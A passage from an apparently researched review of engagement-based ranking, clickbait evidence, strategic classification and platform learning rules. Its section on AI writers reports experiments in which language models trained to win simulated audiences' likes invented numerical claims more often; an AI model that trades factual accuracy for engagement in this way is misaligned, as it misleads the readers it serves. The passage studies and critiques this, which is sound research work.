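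In Serra-Garcia's data, by contrast, summaries with more accurate information got fewer clicks. Across all her summaries, each additional point of click rate was associated with 0.3 points less knowledge among people who read only the summary. Both patterns could be right, because a bare headline may give a reader too little information to tell whether a story interests her, while a headline with three more sentences may give so much that she sees no need to click. The writers also differ, since two-thirds of the freelancers with a public Fiverr profile advertised experience in attracting attention.

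Upworthy, the site whose traffic collapsed after Facebook penalised deceptive headlines, ran more than 27,000 tests between January 2013 and April 2015, and *When curiosity gaps backfire* draws on the full archive. In each test, Upworthy showed visitors a randomly chosen combination of headline and image for the same story, usually from a set of four or five. Because the story is the same in every version, a difference in clicks comes from the packaging or from chance. In the terms of the models, quality stays fixed while gaming varies. The researchers conclude that curiosity gaps can backfire, even on a site that was famous for them. Upworthy's founders had an early success when they renamed a video "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got" and 17 million people watched it, but such successes are easier to remember than the headlines that did worse.

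This matters for the models because an equilibrium requires creators to know what raises engagement. If they overestimate clickbait, they will produce it even when it gains them nothing, leaving users worse off and nobody better off. Creators also have less control over engagement than in the contest models, where the creator who puts in slightly more always wins the slot. In Serra-Garcia's experiment, the writer's identity explained only 2% of the variation in clicks. That much luck would weaken the pressure to outdo rivals, whether through better work or more clickbait.

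*Did clickbait crack the code on virality?* (Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn, 2022) combined 19,386 articles from 27 leading online publishers with data on how often people shared them on Twitter. Clickbait articles got far fewer shares than others. Publishers may save clickbait for weak stories that nobody would have shared anyway, but the gap remained large after adjusting for the articles' topic and sentiment and for how publishers select which articles to bait. The adjustment makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out as random assignment would, because it is only as good as the model of how publishers choose.

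People put their own names to the articles they share, which may be why they are pickier about what they share than what they click on. If so, the assumption that gaming raises engagement holds for only some kinds of engagement. Whether it holds also depends on the kind of gaming. Angry tweets had slightly more favourites in the Twitter data that Immorlica and colleagues used, while withholding information seems to discourage sharing.

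*Click me…!* analyzed reactions, shares and comments on more than 4,400 Facebook posts from ten news sources. Unusual punctuation and stock clickbait phrases were associated with more interaction, and other clickbait features with less. The study had no click counts, which outsiders can seldom get, so a post that drew many clicks but little interaction would look unsuccessful in its data. Neither this study nor the one on Twitter shares measures whether readers were better or worse off.

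### Twenty years of headlines

If clicks reward a certain style, headlines should have drifted towards it since publishers began to measure clicks. *Journalism*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises a study of around 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades, including some from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia. Headlines have become longer and more negative. They contain more question words, more pronouns such as "you", and more full sentences in place of phrases like "Earthquake in Myanmar". The researchers compared them with Upworthy's headlines, as a benchmark for clickbait, and with the titles of scientific preprints, as a contrast. On most of their measures, headlines at both quality papers and tabloids became more like Upworthy's.

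Pietro Nickl, the lead author, interprets this as cultural selection, in which wording that wins clicks gets copied, sometimes without anybody noticing. That would answer the worry about creators who misjudge what works, since a newsroom can end up near the equilibrium just by keeping whatever did well last month. But the study has no data on clicks, and the researchers mention other possible causes, such as a general change in writing style.

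In *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a review of research on online news, Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) report that major German newspapers' headlines are considerably more likely to be emotional online than in print. A change in the language as a whole would have affected both, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. But competition for clicks may not explain it either, because online and print readers may want different things.

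Headline style is also an uncertain measure of gaming. A full sentence can give the reader more information than a noun phrase, and a "how" or "why" may introduce an explanation that the article provides. Because the researchers looked only at headlines, their data can't show whether the articles got better or worse, which is where the models' predictions differ most.

### What Twitter's users wanted to see

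The evidence described so far concerns creators and single items, but Milli and colleagues tested the ranking itself. In their audit, published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025, they also showed participants tweets from their engagement-based and chronological feeds and asked, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. This directly tests whether engagement shows what users want.

Users rated tweets in the engagement-based feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, but they rated the political tweets that the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are statistically significant. The engagement-based feed also keeps people on the platform longer, but it gives them almost no more of what they say they want, and less for political tweets.

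Tweets in the engagement-based feed also seemed to express more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers felt angrier too (by 0.27), and slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and participants thought worse of that side after reading them. It's unclear how long this lasts. Milli and colleagues mention experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on how users felt about the other side.

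They then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated, with the ones the person wanted at the top. This feed was happier and less angry than the engagement-based one. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the other side, so giving people what they ask for does not necessarily give them a more balanced feed. The pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of it, so a platform with millions of tweets to draw on might do better.

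Neither result is a fair test of the theorem that engagement-based ranking leaves identical users worse off than random recommendation, though the overall result goes against it and the political one fits. The reasons are the same as for the retention experiments: a chronological feed is not a random selection, and people wrote the tweets in both feeds for a platform that ranked by engagement. The audit measures what the algorithm selects, while the models are mostly about what creators produce.

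The participants were crowd workers willing to install a browser extension, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated about twenty tweets one after another, whereas a scrolling user can skip a bad tweet in half a second.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a newer audit, instead compares the values expressed in posts with the values users profess. Researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 and had a language model label the values in each post, such as tradition, caring or security. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their professed values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm favoured when it chose among those posts did not (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04),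 and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

This is further evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people care about, but it's less direct than a rating, because a person who ranks caring above security may still be glad to see a post about crime in her neighbourhood. The two audits agree on politics, where they overlap. The earlier one suggests that, outside politics, ranking by engagement doesn't give people less of what they say they want, and may give them slightly more.

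Stated preferences also need some caution. Capozza and colleagues note that across 48 countries and regions, 77% of people in a 2026 survey had watched online news video in the previous week, although a majority said they would rather read the news. The researchers suspect that supply and platform ranking account for much of the growth in video. They may be right, but someone who reads ten articles and watches one clip in a week would truthfully give both answers.

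### AI systems as writers

Serra-Garcia repeated her experiment with GPT-3.5 in place of the freelancers, having it write 360 summaries. The model stuck more closely to its source than the professionals did. When told to inform, it made an average of 5.4 statements per summary, of which 5.2 were accurate. When told to win clicks or shares, it left out accurate details and wrote shorter, easier summaries, like the professionals, but its summaries changed less than theirs and it didn't add material of its own.

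Unlike GPT-3.5, which only followed instructions, the models in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) were trained on what an audience liked. El and Zou gave news articles to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and told them to write posts that would get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. For each article, a model wrote two posts, and twenty simulated users, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose which one they would like. Each simulated user had a short biography from a collection that includes film characters, and one of the users was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

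El and Zou used the verdicts to train the models in two ways. In the simpler method, they trained the models on the posts that most users preferred. In the other, they also trained them to predict the users' comments on both posts, so that the models could learn what had pleased or annoyed the users. On 1,024 new articles, Qwen's posts after training with the second method beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time, and Llama's did so about 52.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement.

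GPT-4o checked each post for disinformation, defined as any number or quantitative claim that was not in the article. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The experiment was repeated with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, income and similar details instead of a biography. The table gives the percentage of posts that GPT-4o flagged.

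| Model and audience | Untrained | Trained on preferred posts | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Qwen, demographic details | 2.70 | 2.38 | 4.79 |
| Llama, biographies | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Llama, demographic details | 5.86 | 4.39 | 5.66 |

The paper's abstract gives the top-row result for Qwen, a 188.6% rise in disinformation and a 7.5% gain in engagement. The number of Qwen's posts with an invented figure rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. In the same conditions, Llama's fell from about 80 to about 57.

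The untrained column shows how much of this could be noise. An untrained model has had no exposure to either audience, so its two rates should be about the same. They differ by one percentage point for Qwen and almost two for Llama, presumably because El and Zou sampled new posts each time. Llama's fall of 2.25 points after training is not much bigger than that. Qwen's rise of more than three points is too large to be explained by sampling chance, but El and Zou repeated the checking of the posts and not the training, so their results don't show how much the rise would vary if they trained the model again.

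With the second training method, both models ended up between 4.8% and 5.7%, wherever they had started. The simulated users may like a certain amount of numerical detail, so that training pulls a cautious model up and a careless one down towards the same level. Four results are too few to establish this, but it would explain why the same pressure made one model worse and the other better. The simpler explanation that competition erodes honesty does not account for that difference.

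The measure checks only for new numbers, so it misses a post that invents a quotation or misstates a cause without adding a number, and it flags a post that adds a correct figure from general knowledge. The other problem El and Zou checked for in social media posts was encouragement of dangerous or illegal behaviour, which became slightly more common in both models with the first audience but, on average, slightly less common with the second.

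In the terms of the content models, this is a contest in which gaming takes no extra effort, since an invented number is as easy to write as a real one, and in which the audience can't check the article. It resembles the variant where users open whatever the platform shows them and creators have no reason to offset gaming with quality. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers know things about the world and can punish an invention in the comments. In their one test on people, 38 participants chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to what the simulation had predicted. They didn't show the social media posts to any human readers, so the gain in engagement for those posts was only among copies of GPT-4o mini. The experiment doesn't measure user welfare.

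El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen posts, so some of the change could come from training on social media posts of any kind. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers trained models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and on the same amount of text from Reddit. As training went on, the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell about as much with Reddit as with Moltbook. The models' answers to questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes also got worse in both cases. Nobody had selected these posts for popularity, so social media text appears to make models less truthful even without pressure to win an audience.

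*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) compares a model trained on the most-liked YouTube comments about climate change with one trained on a random sample of comments. The first model's comments had a predicted-likes score of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for the second, so selecting for popularity had a large effect on predicted engagement beyond that of training on comments in general. However, the scores are estimates based on how closely the new comments resemble existing ones, and a model trained on popular comments is bound to produce text that resembles them. An experiment that trained models on popular posts and on random ones, and had human readers judge both the appeal and the accuracy of the results, would settle more than any of these studies alone.

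## Choosing which signals to reward

In the models, engagement-based ranking counts all engagement equally, whether it comes from quality or gaming. Real platforms record many kinds of response and decide how much each one counts. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites a leaked TikTok document in which a video's score is a weighted sum of its predicted likes, comments, plays and viewing time.

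The weights a platform gives to different signals affect what people post. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it counted each one as five ordinary likes, and evidence from inside the company later linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Another leaked document describes European political parties complaining that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative. A platform that can't observe quality might still encourage it by putting the right weights on the signals it does observe.

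### Rules that people adapt to

The theory comes mostly from strategic classification, which studies how people respond to a published decision rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict success, but parents who knew this could buy books that nobody reads.

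In their model, the office publishes a rule and each family then decides whether to change what the office sees. Suppose admission is worth 2 to a family, a book costs 0.1, and the office wants children from homes that originally had at least 50 books. A family will buy up to 19 books to get in, because 20 would cost as much as admission is worth. If the cut-off is 50, every family with 31 or more books gets in. If it is 69, families that started with 50 or more buy what they need and nobody else finds it worthwhile, so the office makes no mistakes. But the families with 50 to 68 books have spent money on books they didn't want.

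Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when the costs of gaming have a simple structure. They also prove that for arbitrary costs, finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable. On spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

The model evaluates the office by the family's original number of books, so any change in that number counts as gaming. Even if the children read the new books and learned from them, the office would get no credit. This approach suits spam, because a platform doesn't hope that spammers will improve, but it fits creators poorly because a good rule would lead them to make better things.

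### When a score can reward the right effort

*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) contrasts this early work on gaming with *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019), in which people can also improve. In that model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more measures, possibly with diminishing returns, and the evaluator sees only the measures.

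Their main example is a student with a test and some homework. One unit of studying adds 2 to each score. One unit of cheating on the test adds 3 to the test score, and one unit of looking up answers adds 3 to the homework score. Studying raises either score more slowly, but matching one unit of it on both would take 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of looking up answers, or 4/3 units in total. If the whole grade depended on the test, the student would cheat, but if the two scores count equally, studying is the best use of the student's time. If returns don't diminish, studying is also best for any weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds of the grade.

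Now suppose that one unit of studying adds only 1 to each score. The student can get the same gain from 1/3 of a unit of cheating and 1/3 of a unit of looking up answers, then use the remaining 1/3 to raise both scores further. So no grading scheme that rewards higher scores can get the student to study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general. If other activities can raise every measure as much as a desired activity does, with less total effort, then no monotone rule (one that never penalises a higher measure) can lead people to choose the desired activity. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the measures is enough to encourage it. The same holds for a desired mixture of activities. So any kind of effort that people would choose under a more elaborate monotone rule, such as one with bonuses or thresholds, can also be encouraged with well-chosen weights.

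If no combination of other activities can produce the same results on the measures with less effort than the desired activity, then some set of weights rewards that activity at least as much per unit of effort as any other. Kleinberg and Raghavan find those weights with linear programming, the standard method for optimising under linear constraints. How much effort a person has and how fast returns diminish affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

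### Clicks and a satisfaction survey

The same reasoning applies to a creator. Suppose that one unit of quality adds 1 to an item's clicks and 2 to its score in a satisfaction survey, while one unit of gaming adds 3 to its clicks and nothing to the survey. Both take the same effort. If the platform puts a weight of x on clicks and y on the survey, a unit of quality earns x + 2y and a unit of gaming earns 3x. Quality pays better if

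x + 2y > 3x, or y > x.

The survey must therefore have more weight than clicks. With weights of 1 and 1.5, quality earns 4 and gaming earns 3.

Without the survey, the reward is x for a unit of quality and 3x for a unit of gaming, so gaming is rewarded three times as much whatever x is. Kleinberg and Raghavan's test gives the same result, since a third of a unit of gaming produces as many clicks as one unit of quality. With the survey, no amount of gaming can replace quality, because gaming receives no survey points.

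The survey needs much more weight when gaming takes less effort. If a unit of gaming takes γ units of effort, creators do better by improving quality than by gaming only if the survey's weight, y, is more than (3/γ − 1)/2 times the weight on clicks, x. The survey needs more than 2.5 times the weight of clicks at γ = 0.5, and more than 14.5 times at γ = 0.1.

### Why correlations are not enough

The numbers in this example describe how clicks and survey scores change when a creator changes something, but a platform's records show only which things tend to occur together. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that this gap between causation and correlation can't be avoided. They define gaming as a change that affects the prediction but not the predicted outcome, and improvement as a change that affects both.

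Suppose a software company notices that applicants who contribute to open-source projects are better engineers. Contributing might make people better engineers, or good engineers might be more likely to contribute. The company's data could look the same either way, but a reward for contributions would produce better engineers only in the first case.

Their proof shows more generally that no procedure can use records of past behaviour alone to always find a rule that leads people to improve a given outcome, or else report that no such rule exists. If such a procedure existed, we could use it on any two related variables, A and B, to look for a rule that raises B when people can change only A. If A causes B, then under a mild assumption the procedure would find a rule. If B causes A, changing A does nothing to B, so the procedure would report that no rule exists. Repeating this for every related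 pair would reveal the direction of every causal link, but records of past behaviour can't generally reveal these directions.

Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are still possible, but a platform needs experiments or reliable background knowledge to design them. For example, its records may show that people give better survey ratings to videos they watch for longer. Rewarding watch time might help if better videos hold people's attention, but if skilled creators simply tend to make longer videos, it would lead other creators to make their videos longer without improving them.

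A signal can be worth rewarding even if it doesn't cause quality. Likes don't make a video better, but rewarding them will improve videos if making a better video is the easiest way to get more likes. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule that uses only an effect of the outcome still leads people to improve, because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than faking the effect alone. The platform therefore has to know how creators can raise a signal and how hard each way is.

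They also point out that "gaming" usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system. A platform that wants longer sessions might see a video that is harder to stop watching as an improvement.

### Weighing value against noise

Surveys and other direct signals are often scarce, so predictions of them are less reliable than predictions of clicks. Milli, Pierson and Garg work out how much weight to give a noisy signal. In their model, two creators compete for one user. One item is better than the other, and its value to the user is fixed. The platform predicts several responses to each item and ranks the items by a weighted sum of those predictions. The user wants the better item ranked first.

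Two properties of a signal matter to the user. One is its value-faithfulness, meaning how much higher it is on average for the better item than for the worse one. The other is its variance, meaning how far predictions of it tend to stray by chance. They prove that the best weight for each signal is proportional to

value-faithfulness ÷ variance.

Suppose two items differ by one unit of quality and neither creator has gamed the signals, so the better item scores 1 higher on clicks and 2 higher on the survey. If clicks have a variance of 1 and the survey has a variance of 8, the best weights on clicks and the survey are in the ratio 1 to 2/8, or 4 to 1.

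| Weights | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|
| Survey only | 69% |
| Clicks 1, survey 2 (in proportion to value-faithfulness) | 73% |
| Clicks only | 76% |
| Clicks 4, survey 1 | 81% |

With these numbers, weighting the signals by value-faithfulness alone does worse than ignoring the survey.

Creators in the model can also spend effort to raise a signal artificially, and some signals are harder to manipulate than others. Milli, Pierson and Garg find that users do no better when the platform relies on the harder ones. Both creators gain equally from a slightly higher score and need the same effort to raise it, so they manipulate by the same amount and their efforts cancel out. The manipulation hurts only the creators, because each has to keep up with the other, and they would be better off if the platform rewarded signals that are hard to manipulate. Creators waste little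 effort when noise makes the ranking mostly luck, and also when the ranking is so precise that a little more effort wouldn't change the order.

The result for users depends on manipulation not harming them. In the clicks and survey example, with weights of 4 and 1, a creator would earn 12 for a unit of gaming and 6 for a unit of quality. The weights that best sort existing content can therefore be bad at encouraging better content. Milli, Pierson and Garg acknowledge that their result would change if effort could improve an item.

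The result also needs a fair amount of noise. The proof shows only that neither creator gains from a small change in effort, but one may gain from a large change. Suppose the better item is ahead by 1, there is almost no noise, winning is worth 1, and raising a score by e costs e²/2. In the claimed equilibrium, neither creator makes much effort and the worse item almost never wins. Its creator could raise its score by 1.1 at a cost of about 0.6 and win almost every time. With so little noise, the contest would be more like the all-pay auction, where creators randomise, and the worse item would sometimes win.

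### A test on Facebook links

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their formula on six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry) to links shared on Facebook in 2017. They treated "love" as the sign that a user valued a link, and measured the value-faithfulness of the other reactions by their correlation with it. Each month they calculated weights and used them to rank the next month's most viewed links. They compared the results with those from weights that ignored noise and from Facebook's actual weights, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes.

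Their weights produced the most user value, the highest-quality sources, and the least misinformation as judged by Facebook's fact-checking partners. The results on source quality and misinformation are more convincing, because the formula didn't aim for them. User value in this test is a weighted count of the same reactions, so that result mainly shows that allowing for noise helps predict reactions. The test also left out how creators would respond, because the links already existed.

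The researchers suggest replacing "love" by asking users which items they valued. The value-faithfulness of a click would be the share of valued items that users clicked on, minus the share of other items that they clicked on. The formula in the paper instead divides both counts by the total number of items surveyed, so even a useless signal would look valuable if users valued most of what they saw. Both versions measure how clicks relate to value in existing content, and that relationship can change once creators pursue the signal.

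Ease of manipulation is the hardest property to measure, because creators take time to adapt and learn from each other. Milli, Pierson and Garg suggest asking the creators. For example, when YouTube switched from counting views to counting watch time, it warned creators that some of the tactics they had described, such as making videos shorter, might backfire.

### When improvement lasts

The models so far evaluate people once. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that, in this case, a rule can reward improvement only if some way of improving raises a person's score more per unit of effort than every way of gaming. In the example above, gaming is more efficient if clicks are the platform's only signal.

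*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* studies repeated evaluation when improvement lasts. A person keeps part of her real ability from one round to the next, whereas gaming raises her score only in the current round. Let k be the share of ability she keeps, and d the value she puts on a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. A unit of improvement then yields 1 now, dk in the next round, (dk)² in the one after, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − dk). The effective cost of improving is therefore 1 − dk times its cost in a single round. The paper proves that if this is still higher than the cost of gaming, nobody will improve under any set of thresholds.

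On the earlier platform that counts only clicks, gaming brings 3 clicks once, and quality brings 1 click per round for as long as it lasts. If k and d are both 0.8, a unit of quality brings about 2.8 clicks over time, slightly fewer than gaming. If k is 0.9, it brings about 3.6, more than gaming even without a survey. The simulation mentioned earlier, in which no thresholds helped when gaming cost less than 0.28, fits the second case, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

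Lasting improvement makes honest effort possible, but the rule still has to reward that effort. In the paper, people climb through levels with increasing thresholds and rewards, and they drop a level if their score falls too low. Reaching a higher level also adds to their ability, much as a successful creator can afford better equipment. If the thresholds are too low, people game their way up and rely on this boost for the rest of their progress. If they are too high, the effort of keeping up outweighs the benefit.

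One solution is to set each threshold where the boost offsets the ability that people lose between rounds, so someone who gets there honestly won't slip back. The paper proves that people will then climb to any level without gaming if the rewards are high enough and gaming takes enough effort. With k and d at 0.8, gaming has to take at least about 0.48 times as much effort as improving, which is stricter than the minimum of 0.36.

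The design is also sensitive to wrong assumptions about people. In one simulation, a designer who overestimated k by 10% lost 82% of the achievable payoff, and everyone ended up gaming. Underestimating k by 10% lost only 0.4%. Overestimating how much people cared about the future by 10% lost about a third. Both overestimates led to targets that suited more capable or more patient people than the real ones, so it is safer to set low targets.

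How well this applies to creators depends on how long what they build up lasts. Research skills, contacts and a loyal audience can last for years, but the work that went into one video does little for the next. Knowing how to write a teasing headline lasts too, and if the skills for gaming the ranking last as long as the skills for making good content, quality loses its advantage. Frequent changes to the ranking formula could also make creators less patient, since they can't count on a reward next year for what they build now.

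People may improve rather than game a score, even when they are evaluated only once, if there is a limit to how far gaming can raise it. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume that improving takes more effort than gaming but tends to raise a score further. Suppose gaming adds at most 5 points and improving adds up to 10. Someone 3 points below the cut-off will probably game, but someone 7 points below has to improve to reach it. They find that a firm that expects gaming sets a stricter cut-off than one that doesn't, and that this leads unqualified people to improve, while some qualified people still game. A clickbait headline may likewise raise a creator's engagement by only a limited amount.

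### Creators who differ and compete

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a student's grade doesn't depend on how others do, whereas a creator gains exposure by taking it from rivals. In the clicks and survey example, this difference doesn't matter as long as the survey has enough weight. Improving quality then takes the least effort per point, so all creators put their effort into it, and the content is the same as under quality-based ranking. If the weight is slightly too low, identical creators all switch to gaming, up to the limit that users will accept. Real creators differ in how much effort quality and gaming take them, so they would presumably switch at different weights.

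These differences between creators also weaken the case for a simple weighted sum of signals. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, report a result by Tal Alon and co-authors that non-linear rules can achieve more than weighted sums when people differ in how their effort turns into measured results.

For example, suppose the creator described above has a colleague who is an entertainer. One unit of quality brings her 3 clicks and 1 survey point. One unit of gaming, which for her means pestering viewers for good ratings, brings 4 survey points and no clicks. The first creator chooses quality only if the survey has more weight than clicks, and the entertainer only if it has less, so no weights work for both. But suppose each has one unit of effort, and the platform gives an item a large reward for at least 3 clicks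 and 1 survey point, and a smaller one for at least 1 click and 2 survey points. The entertainer can get the large reward only by putting all her effort into quality. The first creator can't get the large reward, and can get the smaller one only through quality.

To design such a rule, the platform has to know a lot about both creators. Ahmadi and colleagues study a similar problem, in which an institution chooses from a list of possible criteria and each person meets whichever is easiest for them. If the institution allows no unqualified person to pass, they give an efficient method for getting as many people as possible to qualify honestly. If it tolerates a few, finding the best criteria becomes computationally intractable.

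### How far surveys can be trusted

Most of these remedies need a signal that gaming doesn't raise much, and a satisfaction survey is the obvious candidate. YouTube uses surveys to estimate how much of people's watch time they valued. But most views have no survey answer, so a platform has to predict the missing answers from clicks, watch time and similar behaviour. If the prediction relies mainly on clicks, gaming that raises clicks will also raise the predicted survey score, and rewarding that score will no longer favour quality.

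As the amount of content grows, each item gets less feedback of every kind. Zou and Xu (2026) describe in *After One-Click Video* how, in the autumn of 2026, many people started making explainer videos by having an AI model write a program that draws them. Zou's team used to need five days for a five-minute science video and now makes three to five in a day. Platforms typically test a new video on a small group of viewers before showing it to more people. Viewers' time is limited, so if the number of new videos grows tenfold, each gets about a tenth as much feedback.

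In Zou and Xu's toy model, 5% of new videos are good, and almost all the videos that pass all three rounds of testing are good. If the number of new videos grows tenfold and the number of good ones stays the same, only about 12% of the videos that pass are good. If creators design the extra videos to just pass the tests, the share falls to about 7% even when the total only triples. These figures depend on invented parameters, but the share would fall regardless. The problem would be worse for surveys than for clicks because fewer people answer surveys.

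Creators can also game the survey, for instance by asking for good ratings or giving a weak video a strong ending. Suppose that in the original example, a unit of gaming changes the survey score by h instead of leaving it unchanged. If quality and gaming take equal effort, creators gain more from quality when y is more than 2/(2 − h) times x.

| Effect of one unit of gaming on the survey (h) | Survey weight needed, if clicks have a weight of 1 |
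|---|---|
| −1 | more than 0.67 |
| 0 | more than 1 |
| 1 | more than 2 |
| 1.5 | more than 4 |
| 2 or more | no weight works |

In the first row, users notice the gaming and mark the item down, which makes the platform's task easier. In the last row, gaming raises the survey score at least as much as quality does and also brings in more clicks. If gaming took only half as much effort as quality, no weight would work once h reached 1.

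## Ranking systems that learn and penalise

Besides choosing which signals to count, a platform that deals with the same creators repeatedly can make a creator's future exposure depend on her past work, or stop showing her work altogether. Most platforms already do some of this, because they learn which content is good by showing it to people. The way they learn affects how hard creators work and how honestly they advertise their work.

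### Learning by showing

The usual model of such learning is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates and wants to find the best one without wasting too many coins on the others. For a platform, the machines are items, and it shows one, observes the response and gradually favours those that do better. If it stops testing too soon, it may get stuck with a mediocre item, but if it tests for too long, it wastes showings on weaker ones.

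Regret is the total shortfall compared with showing the best item every time. Suppose one video is worth 0.6 per showing and another 0.5. A platform that shows the worse one 300 times while finding this out has a regret of 30. It matters how regret grows with the number of showings, T. If it grows like √T, 100 times as many showings bring only ten times the regret, so the average loss per showing keeps shrinking. If it grows in proportion to T, called linear regret, the average loss per showing stays the same however long the platform runs.

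Under the popular family of upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, the platform adds a margin to each item's average result and shows the item with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the platform collects results for that item. In the version called UCB1, the margin is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of showings and n is the number for that item. Suppose that after 1,000 showings, item A has averaged 0.6 over 900 and item B has averaged 0.5 over the other 100. A's total is 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B's is 0.5 + 0.37 = 0.87, so the platform shows B next despite its lower average, because it has fewer results for B.

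Creators can exploit a ranking algorithm that gives each new item trial showings. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) prove in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* that under UCB1 every creator gains by uploading copies of her items, whatever the others do, because each copy gets its own trials. With enough copies of weak items, the platform keeps using showings for tests and its regret grows linearly over time. Their remedy, Hierarchical UCB, applies the UCB rule twice, first to choose a creator by her overall record and then to choose one of her items. Copies then use up their owner's own trials and make her best item harder to find. The method works only if the platform knows which creator owns each item.

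### Why slow learning kills effort

Shin and colleagues treat the quality of each item as fixed, as did the early studies that found favourable results for ranking by ratings. But a YouTuber who makes a new video every week can put more or less work into each one. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026) study such creators in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* and find that standard learning rules lead them to stop putting effort into their content.

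In each round of their model, every creator makes a new item, and the platform picks one creator to show to the user who arrives. It has to pick before anyone has responded to the new items, so it relies on the creators' records. The quality of a new item therefore affects its creator's exposure only in later rounds. The chosen creator earns 1, and every creator bears the cost of its own effort. Effort only raises quality, since the model contains no gaming. As before, d is the weight a creator gives the next round relative to this one.

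The platform uses a rule called Hedge, which picks each creator with a probability proportional to

e^(η × total quality of her past items).

The learning rate η sets how strongly creators' past quality affects the platform's choices. If one of two creators is ahead by 5 units of past quality, the platform picks her 62% of the time with η = 0.1 but only 51% of the time with η = 0.01. The standard way to keep regret low is to shrink η, typically in proportion to 1/√t in round t, so that no single result changes those choices much.

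That caution is what discourages creators. Hu and colleagues ask what a creator would lose by putting no effort into just one item. If the item would have had quality q, her chance of being picked in any later round falls by at most η × q. The later rounds together are worth d + d² + d³ + …, which adds up to d/(1 − d), so she loses at most ηq·d/(1 − d). If the item costs her q^c, where c is at least 1, she will make it only if

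q^c ≤ ηq·d/(1 − d), which means q ≤ (η·d/(1 − d))^(1/(c − 1)).

(The full bound is slightly lower, because it also allows for the platform picking at random some of the time and for the approaching end of the game.)

With d = 0.9 and a quadratic cost, q², the limit is 9η, or about 9/√t. It falls from 0.9 in round 100 to 0.09 in round 10,000 and 0.009 in round 1,000,000. More impatient creators, who have a lower d, stop sooner. In round 10,000, the limit is 0.01 if d is 0.5 and 0.99 if d is 0.99. If cost is proportional to quality, as in the contests described earlier, creators with d = 0.9 stop making any effort after about 80 rounds.

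Actual effort is lower still. When two creators have equal records, one more unit of past quality raises a creator's chance of being picked by only η/4. A creator sets the marginal cost, 2q, equal to the marginal benefit, 9η/4, so in equilibrium q is 9η/8, or about 0.011 in round 10,000. In the one-prize contest, where the platform sees the work before it awards the slot, each of two creators puts in an average effort of 0.5.

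The theorem is weaker when the platform observes only the items it shows, which is the usual situation. Hu and colleagues prove that effort still fades to zero under EXP3, the counterpart of Hedge for this case, but their bound falls much more slowly. With two creators and the numbers above, it is about 2.3 in round 10,000 and doesn't reach 0.09 until about round four billion. A bound of 2.3 rules out very little, because Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023) show in the full version of the paper that no rule could get a creator with these costs to put in effort above 3, where one item costs as much as she could gain from winning every later round. The proof for EXP3 may be loose, and they suspect that part of it is.

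Hu and colleagues conclude more generally that a platform that reacts too slowly to what creators do gives them little reason to invest, though they don't expect real platforms to run these exact rules. This lesson should apply best where exposure depends on a creator's track record. Where a platform tests each new video on a small group of viewers and promotes it based on the results, a good video is rewarded within hours, so the learning rate for the creator's record matters much less.

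Hu and colleagues note that if a platform uses a high learning rate as a remedy, there may be no equilibrium in which all creators make the same steady effort. This is to be expected, because a platform that reacts very strongly to small differences is close to running a winner-takes-all contest, where creators have to be unpredictable.

### Dropping creators who make too little effort

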